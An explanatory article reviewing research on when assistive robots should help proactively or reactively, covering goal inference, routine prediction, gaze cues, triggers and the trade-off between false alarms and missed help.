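# Proactive and reactive help from assistive robots, and the cost of acting too early

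## What proactive and reactive assistance mean

Assistive robots include robotic arms that feed people with spinal cord injuries, wheelchairs that steer through crowded rooms, and household machines that fetch and tidy. According to *Helping People Through Space and Time* (2022), a review of more than 200 papers, these robots all choose their own actions to serve a goal set by a person. Such a robot can wait until someone asks for help, or it can act first.

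A person walks into the kitchen in the morning and sets a mug on the counter while a robot stands by the cupboard. The robot could fetch the box of tea immediately, wait until the person has opened two wrong cupboards, or wait until the person asks for the tea. The robot does the same task in each case, but its value to the person depends on the timing. Fetching the box immediately saves the most effort, but it is also most likely to bring the wrong box, because the person has not yet done anything to show whether they want tea or coffee. A request removes that doubt, but by then the robot can save the person much less effort.

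When to help is therefore a separate question from what help to give, and some engineers design systems that handle the two separately. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a pot about to boil over, where the hard part is noticing in time that someone should step in. The paper's system runs two models at once. One monitors the scene and outputs only whether to stay silent or respond. The other monitors the same scene and determines whom to address and what to do, but outputs nothing until the first model signals a response.

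### The basic terms

A *goal* is what the person is trying to achieve, here a cup of tea. The robot cannot observe the goal directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible goal, such as 60% tea and 40% coffee. This set of probabilities is the robot's *belief*.

In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) call a request explicit when it specifies what the robot should do, and implicit when it is a vaguer instruction or cue that leaves the robot to fill in the rest. They count some uses of gaze and partial joystick commands as implicit requests, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of "request". Pointing at a cupboard is a way of asking for something, but someone who glances at it may only be thinking, in which case the glance is evidence about their goal rather than a request.

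A *correction* is anything the person does to undo, redirect or reject the robot's help. If the robot moves a cereal bowl to the counter, the person can accept the help by eating there, or correct it by putting the bowl back or carrying it to the dining table.

*On-request help* means the robot acts only when the person asks. *Reactive help* means it acts only after a signal of need, which may be a request or visible difficulty, like the two wrong cupboards. On-request help is the strictest kind of reactive help. *Proactive help* means the robot acts on a predicted need, before any request or visible difficulty. A robot that fetches tea when the person sets down a mug is being proactive, even if the need seems obvious, because setting down a mug is neither a request nor a sign of difficulty.

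The robot that Liu and colleagues built is a borderline case. It watches a tabletop, waits until the person has finished moving an object, compares the table before and after, and then either makes the next move itself or waits. On the definitions above it is proactive, because the person has not asked for help or shown any difficulty. It could also be called reactive, because it responds to something the person did, and *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for a similar system that responds to changes in the scene.

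### What researchers mean by "reactive"

That disagreement is typical. "Reactive" has at least three established senses in this literature, plus a few isolated ones, and they differ enough to mislead anyone who compares results across studies.

Reactive assistance most often means help on request. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), people built a coloured brick tower from memory, and the reactive robot fetched a brick or named the next colour only when they asked aloud. In *When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026), which took place in an escape room, the reactive robot passed on scheduled hints but otherwise answered only remarks that contained its name. *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates* (Edgar, Aygun and colleagues) uses "reactive" to describe only how its robots communicate. They patrol a simulated spaceship for broken parts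 without instruction, but report what they find only when a person prompts them.

In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, a study of three kinds of initiative, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues use "reactive" for help given after the robot detects difficulty. Their reactive robot tracks the task and steps in when the next expected stage is not reached in time. Help on request is a separate condition, called "human-initiated". The reactive robot in the brick-tower study therefore corresponds to the human-initiated robot in this earlier one, a difference that Arreghini and colleagues point out. A claim such as "people prefer proactive to reactive robots" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of reactive robot was tested.

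In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) use a third sense, which doesn't depend on signals of need. They call assistance reactive when the robot already has both the person's goal and the person's way of pursuing it.

Some papers use these terms differently. In *Anticipation and Proactivity*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu call a robot reactive if it responds to what the person is doing now. When a person walks over to hand it an object, their reactive robot heads for where the hand is, while their anticipatory robot heads for where it predicts the hand will be 2.5 seconds later. They reserve "proactive" for a robot that tries to change what it predicts, for instance by telling a person on a roundabout path that a shorter one exists. A robot that fetches tea early for a tea drinker would only be anticipatory. In *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, Buyukgoz, Grosinger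 and colleagues (2022) define "reactive" more broadly, as any response to an explicit request or an external event, which might well include the boiling pot.

The "proactive" condition in the brick-tower study also included reactive help. The robot acted on a predicted need when it fetched a distant brick as soon as the person began a new layer. But it also flashed red and said "Error" when the person used a wrong colour, which is reactive help because a mistake that has already happened is a visible difficulty.

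### Three levels of proactivity

Patel and Chernova order assistance by how much the robot is missing. They write the robot's policy, the rule that picks its next action, as a function of four inputs:

$$a^r_t = \pi^r(g_t,\ \pi^h,\ s_t,\ \xi_{0:t-1})$$

Here $g_t$ is the person's goal, $\pi^h$ is the person's policy (how they pursue a goal), $s_t$ is the current state of the house, and $\xi_{0:t-1}$ is the history of what the person and the robot have done so far. The levels of assistance come from removing some of these inputs.

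At level 0, *reactive assistance*, the robot has all four. For example, a person tells the robot exactly which dishes to move from the dishwasher to which shelf, then leaves for work. The instruction specifies the whole task, and because nobody is home, the robot doesn't need to predict what anyone will do.

At level 1, *collaborative proactive assistance*, the robot has the goal but not the person's policy, which is how they go about reaching it. For example, if the two are laying a table for six, the robot has to work out from watching whether the person puts out all the plates first or finishes one place setting at a time, and then fit its own work around that.

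At level 2, *unprompted proactive assistance*, the robot has neither. Nobody has mentioned breakfast, but on past mornings the person came down at eight and ate cereal, so the robot puts out the bowl and the box at ten to eight. Patel and Chernova concentrate on this level because it is the only one where the person doesn't have to delegate. They also test it with a simulated user who reacts to the robot.

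The levels rank missing information, not timing. On a factory line where the order of every movement is fixed in advance, a robot can hold out the next part before the worker reaches for it, which is proactive but still level 0. In the home, proactive help tends to be at a higher level, because a robot that acts before anyone has spoken usually has to guess the goal as well. The example of the person with the mug is a level 2 problem.

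### Predicting a need and acting on it

Even if a robot correctly predicts that a person will want tea, it shouldn't necessarily fetch it. Patel and Chernova separate *anticipation*, which predicts a need, goal or action, from *planning*, which determines what the robot does about it. Planning compares how the day would go with the robot's help and without the robot, to determine whether the person would achieve more of what they value and whether they would spend less effort. Patel and Chernova criticise a family of earlier systems that combine the two steps by predicting the person's next action and then performing it, which in effect assumes that all the person's actions take the same effort.

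Buyukgoz and colleagues distinguish robots that infer a person's intention from robots that forecast the state of the world. The first kind might open a door the person is about to walk through, and the second might suggest an umbrella because rain is on the way. In their account, either kind of reasoning can lead the robot to act now, act later or not act at all.

Several recent systems make inaction an explicit output. About once a second, Lee and colleagues' robot either names a task or returns a "no act" label. Liu and colleagues instruct their model to wait whenever more than one next move is plausible. A robot can also prepare to help without completing the action. *Helping People Through Space and Time* describes a robot serving smoothie ingredients that moves towards the fruit the customer will probably want next, but waits for the order before grasping anything. A robot can make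 an easy, reversible move on a weak prediction, but may need to hold back from a more consequential one even when its prediction is strong.

### The two errors and who bears them

A robot can err by acting wrongly or too soon, or by helping too late or not at all. *PRISM* (2026), which is about software assistants, calls these errors false alarms and misses. False alarms erode trust and add mental load, while misses mean that timely help isn't given. Vitry and colleagues describe the same two errors for robots in groups, where a robot that contributes unasked may interrupt people, and one that waits to be called by name may miss a chance to help.

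Acting wrongly and acting too soon are different faults, though they often look alike to an observer. A robot that brings coffee to a tea drinker has misjudged what the person wants. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the right action depends only on timing. When there is an empty bowl on the desk, the robot should bring cereal if the person is about to eat, or clear the bowl away if they have finished.

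Both wrong help and missing help burden the person more than the robot. Patel and Chernova note that the robot's wear and battery use are small enough that researchers often set them to zero. If the robot gives the wrong help, the person has to undo it or hunt for a cereal bowl left on the wrong shelf. If the robot doesn't help when it should, the person does the job alone or stops to ask. Errors can also affect other people. In the escape room, two players were working together, and a remark that was useful to one could interrupt the other's train of thought.

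Whether a false alarm is worse than a miss depends on the person and the task. For an able-bodied person making a hot drink, a false alarm is generally worse, because it leaves them worse off than having no robot, while a miss leaves them no worse off. A miss can be worse when the chance to act does not come back, as with the boiling pot, and especially when the person cannot lift a fork and so cannot eat without help. Misses are also harder to notice than a mistake like a bowl in the wrong place, because the person just appears to be getting on with breakfast. Lee and colleagues find missed chances by having a model review each day's video for steps that the person did alone and the robot could have done.

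A single measure can make a proactive assistant look better than it is. Yang and colleagues compared systems that had a standing role but no named task. Dispider made even fewer unwarranted responses than their own system, which made 0.18 a minute, but largely because it hardly ever responded. Its F1 score, which combines the share of responses that were warranted with the share of warranted moments that got a response, was only 1.09%. The F1 score can also mislead on its own. LiveStar's was within 1.5 percentage points of their system's, yet it made 7.65 unwarranted responses a minute, or about one every eight seconds, which few people would tolerate at home.

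### The tea-or-coffee example

Adding numbers to the example of the person with the mug makes the choice between acting and waiting easier to follow. Lee and colleagues describe almost the same ambiguity, in which one user who sets out a mug wants coffee and another wants hot water for tea. They observe that a robot can't tell which drink the user wants from the scene alone, because that depends on the user's habits.

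The person wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The robot can fetch either box immediately, or wait until the person has taken one or two more steps.

| | At once | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right box | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong box, left uncorrected | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| No help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Zero means the morning goes as it would have without a robot. The right box is worth less with each step because the person has already done more of the work. The penalty for the wrong box is 8 whenever it arrives, assuming nobody corrects the mistake.

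Waiting also gives the robot information. The person's next step, such as reaching for the teapot or the coffee filters, matches the drink they want 90% of the time and the other drink 10% of the time, whether they want tea or coffee. The 90% applies to a step the person takes unaided, before the robot has put either box in front of them.

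## Inferring what the person wants

A robot can work out what someone wants in two main ways. It can infer their goal from what they are doing now. For example, if they reach for the teapot, they might want tea. It can also learn their habits over several weeks and predict what they will need before they start, such as tea if they take it from the cupboard at about eight every morning. Researchers have mostly developed the two approaches separately, and each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

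### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Goal inference updates the robot's belief each time the person does something, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal and $u$ is the action the robot has just observed. The prior $P(g)$ is the probability the robot gave that goal before observing the action. The likelihood $p(u \mid g)$ is how probable the action would be if $g$ were the person's goal. The sum runs over every goal $g'$ on the robot's list, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

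If the person in the tea-or-coffee example reaches for the teapot, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for tea and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for coffee. The robot's belief in tea rises to tea's share of the total, 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93. If the person reaches for the coffee filters instead, the belief falls to 0.14. One tea-like step and one coffee-like step cancel out, leaving the belief at 0.6.

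The 90% is an assumption of the example. A real robot needs some rule for how likely each action is under each goal, including actions it has never seen this person take. A common choice is the *noisily rational* model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

$$p(u \mid g) \propto \exp(Q_g(u))$$

$Q_g(u)$ is the value of taking action $u$ when the goal is $g$, assuming the person does the rest of the task well. A direct move towards the goal has a higher value than a detour. The exponential turns these values into positive weights, and $\propto$ means that each weight still has to be divided by the total for all the available actions. People in this model sometimes choose poor actions, but the worse an action is, the less often they choose it. The 90:10 split in the example means the teapot is worth about 2.2 units more than the filters to a tea drinker, because $e^{2.2}$ is about 9.

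Many versions multiply $Q$ by a constant, $\beta$, which sets how consistently people choose the best action. At $\beta = 0$ they act at random, so watching them reveals nothing about what they want. Halving $\beta$ in the example cuts the 90% to 75%, and the same reach for the teapot then raises the robot's belief that the person wants tea only to 0.82. If engineers assume people are more consistent than they are, the robot will become confident too soon.

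*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) applies this kind of model to shared control, in which a person's commands and the robot's assistance jointly move one device. It assumes that users know their goal, pursue it almost optimally, with some randomness, and act without knowing about the assistance. The last assumption is reasonable for the first reach towards the teapot, but much less so once the robot has started to help.

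### Predicting needs from routine

A robot that predicts from a person's routine doesn't have to wait for them to reach for something. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) framed the problem as predicting where household objects will be. A prediction that the mug will move from the cupboard to the counter also specifies what the robot should carry and where. The paper introduced HOMER, a dataset that tracks objects through more than 50 days of everyday activity in five simulated households, and a neural network that learns from it.

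Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, improved on that network with a system called SLaTe-PRO. It works in ten-minute steps:

1. It records where every object is and, if an activity-recognition system is available, a label such as "having breakfast".
2. It compresses what has changed since the previous step into a list of 16 numbers.
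3. A second network reads the sequence of these lists so far, together with the time of day, and predicts the next one. Repeating this three times covers the next half hour.
4. A decoder turns the predictions back into probabilities for where each object will be. The robot then moves the objects it expects the person to move, to the places it expects them to go.

Patel and colleagues trained SLaTe-PRO on 60 days of observations from each of three simulated households and tested it on ten further days. It had an F1 score of 0.57 for predicting which objects would move and where, compared with 0.43 for the 2022 network. Even without activity labels it scored 0.52, because its predictions take earlier events into account. For example, someone who had breakfast a few hours ago is unlikely to have it again.

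Prediction accuracy depends heavily on how regular the person is. In one household, the time the person used the toothpaste had a standard deviation of only five minutes, and every method scored 0.97 on the toothpaste. About 30% of object movements belonged to activities whose start times had a standard deviation of more than an hour, and on these SLaTe-PRO scored 0.43. Patel and colleagues found that many irregular choices had no observable cue, so a model could only guess from how often the person made each choice. In their demonstration, a real robot learned that its user usually had an apple and coffee for breakfast and sometimes had cereal, so its help failed on the cereal days.

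A system that trains separately in each home also has to start again in the next one. If it continues training instead, it overwrites what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Bartoli, Doğan and Leite (2024) measured this in *STREAK* by training the 2022 network on five HOMER households in turn. The network correctly predicted 44% of object moves in the first household immediately after training on it, but only 9% after training on the second.

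Their own system, STREAK, reduces forgetting in two ways. It keeps a small sample of data from earlier households and trains on it again alongside the new data, with older households contributing less. It also adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i^{k} - \theta_i^{k-1})^2$$

$\theta_i^{k}$ is the network's $i$-th parameter while it learns household $k$, and $\theta_i^{k-1}$ is its value after the previous household. $F_i$ measures how much that parameter mattered to earlier predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages changes to important parameters while leaving the network free to change unimportant ones.

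After all five households, STREAK correctly predicted an average of 25.2% of object moves ten minutes ahead, compared with 17.5% for the network without these protections. This is a clear improvement, but the robot would still miss or misplace about three in four of the objects people moved. Each household has one simulated resident with fixed habits, so the test measures how well a robot copes with moving between homes, but not how well it copes when a resident's habits change.

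### What each approach needs and misses

The goal-inference systems that Patel and Chernova review need a complete list of possible goals in advance. They also need records of past actions labelled with the goal behind each one, which take a lot of work to produce. These systems help only with a task the person has already begun. They don't account for habits, so they can't use the time of day to predict that someone will want coffee at eight o'clock, or predict that the person will add cream and sugar.

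That last weakness comes from how engineers have built these systems, not from Bayes' rule, whose prior can reflect a person's habits. For example, the 0.6 for tea could be the share of past mornings on which this person drank tea.

Routine prediction needs no list of goals or labelled goals, but it needs weeks of observation, and it learns a pattern of movements without the reason for them. Suppose a person normally carries a bowl, cereal and milk to the table, but today puts the bowl back and picks up the car keys. A robot that represents "breakfast" as a goal can abandon the whole plan at once, while one that only predicts movements may still bring the milk. SLaTe-PRO's activity labels help with this problem but can also mislead the system. Patel and colleagues describe cases in which the user said they would not be having cereal, and the system predicted oatmeal because it had wrongly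 predicted with certainty that they were about to have breakfast. Patel and Chernova found that both SLaTe-PRO and STREAK do far worse once a simulated person reacts to the robot.

Patel and Chernova's system, GAP, combines the two approaches. A language model identifies goals in the household's activity logs and labels past actions with them, so nobody has to do this by hand. GAP then learns the usual order of steps for each goal. It infers the current goal from what the person is doing, and a separate network predicts which goal will come next and when.

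This design allows a comparison between help with a goal the person is already pursuing and help with one they have not started. With a scripted simulated user, 80% of GAP's actions towards current goals were correct, compared with 64% towards future goals. With a simulated user who responded more flexibly to the robot, the figures were 62% and 53%. GAP was therefore 9 to 16 percentage points less precise when it acted before the person had started.

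### Goals that nobody listed in advance

GAP draws its list of goals from past behaviour, so it can't recognise a goal that the person has never pursued. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for people who control a robot arm with a joystick. It uses a *particle filter*, which represents a belief as a changing set of weighted guesses, or particles. Each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven".

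A language model supplies the guesses. It receives a description of the scene and a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected, and proposes likely next goals in many parallel calls. The system groups proposals that mean the same thing and estimates how much of the range of likely goals it has covered:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up only once. The system stops when $\hat{C}$ reaches 0.95, for example when only 2 of 40 proposals are one-offs. It then drops the one-offs and uses each remaining goal's count as its prior. This keeps the list short but favours conventional goals over unusual ones that the person might have.

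The system then updates the weights with Bayes' rule, using a simpler likelihood than the noisily rational model:

$$p(u \mid g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\mathrm{sim}(u, a_g) + 1]\big)$$

Here $a_g$ is the movement the robot would make towards goal $g$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between that movement and the person's joystick command. It equals 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the oven and a sponge start out equally likely, $\beta$ is 1, and the person pushes straight towards the oven and at right angles to the sponge. The belief in the oven rises to 73% after one update and 88% after two. If the command points away from every goal on the list, the robot stops helping and leaves the person in full control. The language model then uses the mismatch in its next proposals.

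Fu and colleagues compared the method with a plain joystick and two other assistance systems in a study of 12 people. On tasks for which the robot already had suitable skills, the particle filter identified goals more accurately than CASPER, a system that commits to a single guess and then takes over. With the new method, people finished tasks about as quickly as with the plain joystick but spent less of that time operating the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new method. The researchers put visual markers on the objects to keep recognition errors from affecting the comparison. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works when the robot misidentifies an object.

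### Cues that arrive early

A robot can also infer a goal sooner by using evidence that appears before the main action, such as gaze. According to *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy*, people handling objects look at the one they want before they start moving towards it.

*Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016) applies this idea to the smoothie-serving robot mentioned earlier. Huang and Mutlu trained a classifier on 276 recorded exchanges in which one person, the customer, asked another for sandwich ingredients. The classifier used four features: how often the customer glanced at an ingredient, how long the first glance lasted, the total length of all glances, and which ingredient the customer looked at last. On the recordings, it predicted the next request with 76% accuracy about 1.8 seconds before the customer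 spoke.

In the live experiment, 24 people wearing eye-tracking glasses ordered from a menu of 12 fruits. Each person ordered five fruits from a robot that used their gaze and five from a robot that waited for the spoken request. The robot that used gaze moved its arm further towards the predicted fruit as its confidence grew.

The system correctly predicted which fruit the person would order 56% of the time, compared with 8% to 13% for random guessing. In 8 of the 120 trials the person looked at nothing on the menu, and in another 18 they looked at other fruits but not the one they ordered. Huang and Mutlu suggest that some people had already chosen during the previous order, and that the eye tracker was sometimes wrong. They report 77.5% accuracy when the person had glanced at the right fruit, but their counts give 67 correct predictions in 94 such trials, or 71%.

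Even with these errors, the robot that predicted requests grasped the requested fruit an average of 6.3 seconds after the request, compared with 8.8 seconds for the robot that waited. It was faster on average even when its prediction was wrong (7.4 seconds), partly because many wrong predictions were for a neighbouring fruit, so the arm was already close. A wrong guess would have been much worse if the robot had put the fruit in the blender. One participant said the robot went for what they were looking at "before I even made a decision". Gaze is limited as evidence because people look at options they are considering as well as options they have chosen.

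The timing of a correction can also help a robot infer what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it fitted blocks into matching holes. Some of the robot's planned movements were deliberately wrong, and people could take hold of the arm to redirect it whenever they wanted. They did so 3,585 times.

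Someone who wants the block in the blue hole has little reason to intervene until the arm turns away from that hole. Wang and colleagues estimated, for each possible target, how likely a person with that target would be to step in at the moment they did, and combined this with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first pushed it. Combining timing with position and direction located the target better than timing alone or position and direction alone when the analysis covered corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's planned movement. When it also included the latest corrections, position and direction did better without timing, probably because people's hands were already close to the target. Once the person had let go of the arm, timing added nothing, because the place where they released it nearly identified the target.

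The same data provide a test of the noisily rational model. Wang and colleagues compared two predictors of when people would intervene. One used only the Boltzmann measure of how efficient the robot's path was, and the other added six features, such as whether the arm was moving directly towards the goal. The fuller model was consistently better at identifying when people would intervene, so path efficiency alone doesn't explain their decisions. For a designer choosing when the robot should help, the drawback of corrections is that they can speed up its response to a mistake only after it has made one.

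### How accuracy rises as the action unfolds

How early a robot can act depends on how quickly its predictions improve as the person gets further into the action. Neither study measures this directly. Huang and Mutlu's 76% applies to a single point, 1.8 seconds before the request, and the percentages in Wang and colleagues' study refer to how much of its own movement the robot had completed, not how much of the person's action it had seen.

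To show how much the answer can vary, the table gives the calculated accuracy of the robot's best guess in two illustrative cases. In one, the person is choosing between tea and coffee. In the other, a kitchen has 64 equally likely goals, and each step the person takes halves the remaining possibilities. In both cases, each step has a 90% chance of pointing toward the person's actual goal, independently of the other steps.

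| Steps observed | Tea or coffee | 64 possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 2 | 92% | 5% |
| 3 | 97% | 9% |
| 6 | 99% | 53% |

With two drinks, almost all of the improvement comes from the first step, and waiting for the second adds only two percentage points. With 64 goals, the robot is still usually wrong after three steps and is right only about half the time after six, when the person may have nearly finished. Patel and Chernova also point out that when there are many possible goals, the robot's belief can take so long to settle that no time is left to help. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani and colleagues (2017) note that a confident prediction may be impossible until the user has almost reached the goal, so they have the robot give help that is useful for several goals at once.

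Knowing the person's routine can make accuracy rise much faster in the first few steps. If the time of day narrows the 64 goals to four equally likely ones, two steps are enough for 81% accuracy, as long as the person's goal that day is one of the four.

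## Choosing what triggers the robot to help

A *trigger* is the event that makes the robot consider helping. It limits how early help can arrive, but the robot may still not act if it is too unsure of the person's goal. The table applies five triggers to the kitchen example, roughly from latest to earliest.

| Trigger | In the kitchen | What it establishes | What delays help | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
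| Request | The person asks for the tea | They want help now | The time before they ask | They ask late or never |
| Stalled or failed action | They open a second wrong cupboard | Something is probably holding them up | The time they spend struggling | The robot mistakes a pause for difficulty |
| Completed action | They set a mug on the counter | That step is finished | The step itself, plus the robot's processing | Several next steps are plausible |
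| Predicted routine | It is five to eight | They usually want tea about now | Little or nothing | Today is different |
| Sign of danger | The kettle is boiling dry | Harm is likely whatever they want | The time the robot takes to recognise it | The robot is too slow, or the hazard isn't real |

Danger can arise at any stage. It comes last because the robot may have to act before the person has noticed anything.

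### Requests

A request is the best evidence that someone wants help, but people put off asking. San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, measured this delay in 20 people assembling a 32-piece puzzle alongside a robot arm. The researchers hid the 23rd piece in a cardboard box so that everyone would need help. Participants could get help from a human assistant outside the room by saying "need help". On average, people took 2.1 minutes to ask after realising they needed help. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked. Two people failed to finish the puzzle, and another two finished it without the hidden piece.

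How long people wait before asking for help probably depends on who provides it. Thirteen participants worried about bothering the assistant and seven about being judged, and some expected that they would ask a robot sooner. The study couldn't test that prediction because its robot arm fetched pieces but couldn't answer questions.

When people ask for help also depends on who they are and what they lose by asking. In *Towards a Computational Approach for Proactive Robot Behaviour in Assistive Tasks* (2023), Cucciniello, Andriella and Rossi recorded when 83 players of an online memory game asked a virtual robot for hints. They used a questionnaire to sort the players into four types, and those they called "Conquerors" waited longest on average. The researchers plan to use this timing to teach a robot when to offer help unprompted. However, players lost between one and four points for each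 hint, so a robot trained on these requests would learn when players thought a hint was worth losing points for, which may be later than when it first became useful.

A robot can misinterpret even a clear request. When Liu and colleagues told their robot to move an item of the "same kind" as one already on a mat, it often interpreted this as an identical object and did nothing. Changing the wording to "same category" cut these errors from 28 to 6 in 60 trials.

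Some signals fall between a request and visible difficulty. The robot in *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) offers to come over if someone silently turns to face it or reaches a part of the task known to be hard. Many people may prefer not to ask for help. In the brick-tower study, 67% of Arreghini and colleagues' participants preferred the proactive robot, even though robot help made the task take longer.

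### Stalled or failed actions

A robot that responds to visible difficulty can help before the person asks. In the puzzle study, people showed signs of needing help for 28% of the task. For most of that time the signs were mild, such as pausing or looking back and forth. The 20 participants asked for help only 27 times in total, so many of these pauses probably passed without help. A robot that responded to every pause would have saved some people minutes of frustration but also interrupted people who were just thinking. Six participants said that very prompt help can be annoying or inefficient.

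Recognising difficulty from video is also hard outside familiar tasks. In *From Detection to Anticipation*, Feng, Wray and Mayol-Cuevas (2025) adapted existing video models to detect struggle as it happened. The models reached 70–80% mean average precision, which measures how reliably they ranked frames showing struggle above other frames. They did slightly worse when predicting struggle up to two seconds ahead. On unfamiliar types of activity, they beat random guessing by only 4–20%.

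One reason may be that struggle looks different in different activities, as *EvoStruggle* (2025) suggests. People in that dataset also spent less of their time struggling as they repeated a task, so a detector tuned to beginners may produce more false alarms as its user improves. *A Scenario-Knowledge-Driven Pipeline for Just-in-Time Assistance* (2026) notes that a robot may also treat a sensible but unusual way of doing something as a mistake.

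Under the stricter condition in *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the robot should help only when a false belief or an unstated goal is blocking the person's progress. In one simulated scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot knows it is in the refrigerator, but does nothing while the mistake makes no difference to him. Once David looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot brings it to him. This is reactive help, even though the robot could have predicted the problem earlier. David loses some time searching, but his search shows that he wants the apple now.

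The MindClaw system keeps separate records of where objects are and where each person believes those objects are. At each step, it can update these records, reason about whether someone needs help, generate an action, or do nothing. In simulated homes, it stayed silent in 99.9% of the episodes in which nobody needed help. When someone did need help, it intervened at the right time in only 35.7% of episodes and completed the task in 14.4%.

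Zhang and colleagues tested nine existing models, and none intervened at the right time in more than about 12% of the episodes that called for help. One of them, OneThinker, never acted, yet its scores for silence and intervention averaged 50%, compared with 67.8% for MindClaw.

### Completed actions

A robot can act earlier still if it treats each step the person finishes as a possible cue. The tabletop system built by Liu and colleagues, introduced earlier as a borderline case between proactive and reactive help, does this in six steps:

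1. A depth camera tracks the height of everything on the table and detects when something changes.
2. Once the table is still again, the system checks that the change has lasted and that nothing is obstructing the view. It keeps one image from before the action and one from after, with nothing in between.
3. It gives each object in the second image a number.
4. It sends both images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model predicts the person's next move and chooses whether the robot should pick up an object and place it somewhere, or wait.
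5. A separate program reads the model's reasoning as it appears. If the reasoning settles on the same object three times in a row, the program stops it and asks the model for a final plan.
6. The robot carries out the plan and checks the result. If the check fails, it can try once more.

The fifth step, *early stopping*, prevents the model from reasoning at length after it has found an answer, but it also removes the option to wait. The request for a final plan includes a statement that the model has already decided to pick up, say, object 4, and an instruction not to reconsider. The model can then choose only where to put object 4, even if further reasoning would have led it to conclude that none of the objects is suitable.

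The robot can still wait if the reasoning ends without selecting an object. If the model has considered several objects, the robot usually asks the person to choose between them, with waiting as one of the options. If the model has not proposed any object, the robot follows the model's original answer, which may be to wait.

Liu and colleagues first tested the system on 120 events in which there was exactly one right move:

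- In 60, the person added a block to an unfinished equation and the robot had to complete it.
- In 30, the person sorted three items onto fruit and vegetable mats and the robot had to place the fourth.
- In 30, the person put down a peeler and the robot had to move the potato to the cutting board.

The robot made the right move unaided in 105 trials and after asking a question in another nine, for a combined success rate of 95.0%. All six failures were in the sorting task. A version that received explicit instructions did about as well, at 95.8%.

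The timing of the trigger made a large difference. The system's success rate fell to 27.5% when it consulted the model every two seconds instead of after each completed action, and to 31.7% when it did so every second. The images often showed an action still in progress, so the plan was out of date by the time the robot could carry it out. Removing the "before" image reduced success to 84.2%, and removing early stopping reduced it to 75.8%.

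Waiting was never the right answer in these 120 trials, so they couldn't show the harm in removing that option. The researchers therefore ran 150 boundary cases. In 90 of them, help was optional, for example because the person had put down a knife that could be used on several foods. The robot either waited or made a reasonable move in 82.2% of these. In the other 60, only waiting was right, because no block completed the equation or because the person had put down a scoop that suited none of the foods. The robot waited in 76.7% of these and wrongly picked something up in the other 14.

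Early stopping may have caused some of those 14 errors, but the comparison without early stopping covered only the main trials. Explicit instructions made the robot even more likely to act when it shouldn't. It wrongly picked something up in 50% of these cases, compared with 40% when it had only a general goal, such as helping to complete the equation. A request is good evidence that someone wants help, but it can lead a robot to act when there is nothing useful it can do.

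The system also had a median latency of 8.9 seconds. Someone who knows which block comes next could easily place it in that time, so this trigger is most useful when the person pauses between steps.

### Predicted routines

If a completed action could lead to several next steps, the person's habits can help the robot choose between them. Lee and colleagues store these habits in a Procedural Assistance Memory (PAM), which records when a particular person has needed help and what kind. The PAM is a text file that a vision-language model reads along with recent video.

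PAM divides a routine into phases, such as preparing breakfast and eating it. Each phase has rules that link a cue to a task, and a list of events, such as picking up a spoon, that mark the start of another phase. The cue should come before the person starts something the robot could do for them. For example, if they sit down with an empty bowl, the robot should bring the cereal before they get up to fetch it. At the end of each day, the model revises the file using any feedback and the video review.

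The researchers tested PAM on five days of a desk routine with six tasks, including bringing milk and throwing away a used wipe. The average delay between when help became appropriate and the system's first correct prediction fell from about five seconds on the first day to one second on the fifth. A simple list of rules, without the phases, stopped improving early. A system triggered by changes in the scene, with no memory of earlier days, rarely predicted that help was needed.

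PAM was faster partly because it acted more readily, and it was worse than the more cautious systems at recognising when nobody needed help. The timing results also come from recorded video, so they don't show how the person would have reacted to early help. When the researchers changed the person's routine from eating cereal to taking vitamins, PAM recovered after one end-of-day update, so a user who changed their habits might get a day of outdated help.

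PAM still waits for a cue from the person. A robot that acts on the time of day alone can help even earlier, but it can rely only on past behaviour.

### Signs of danger

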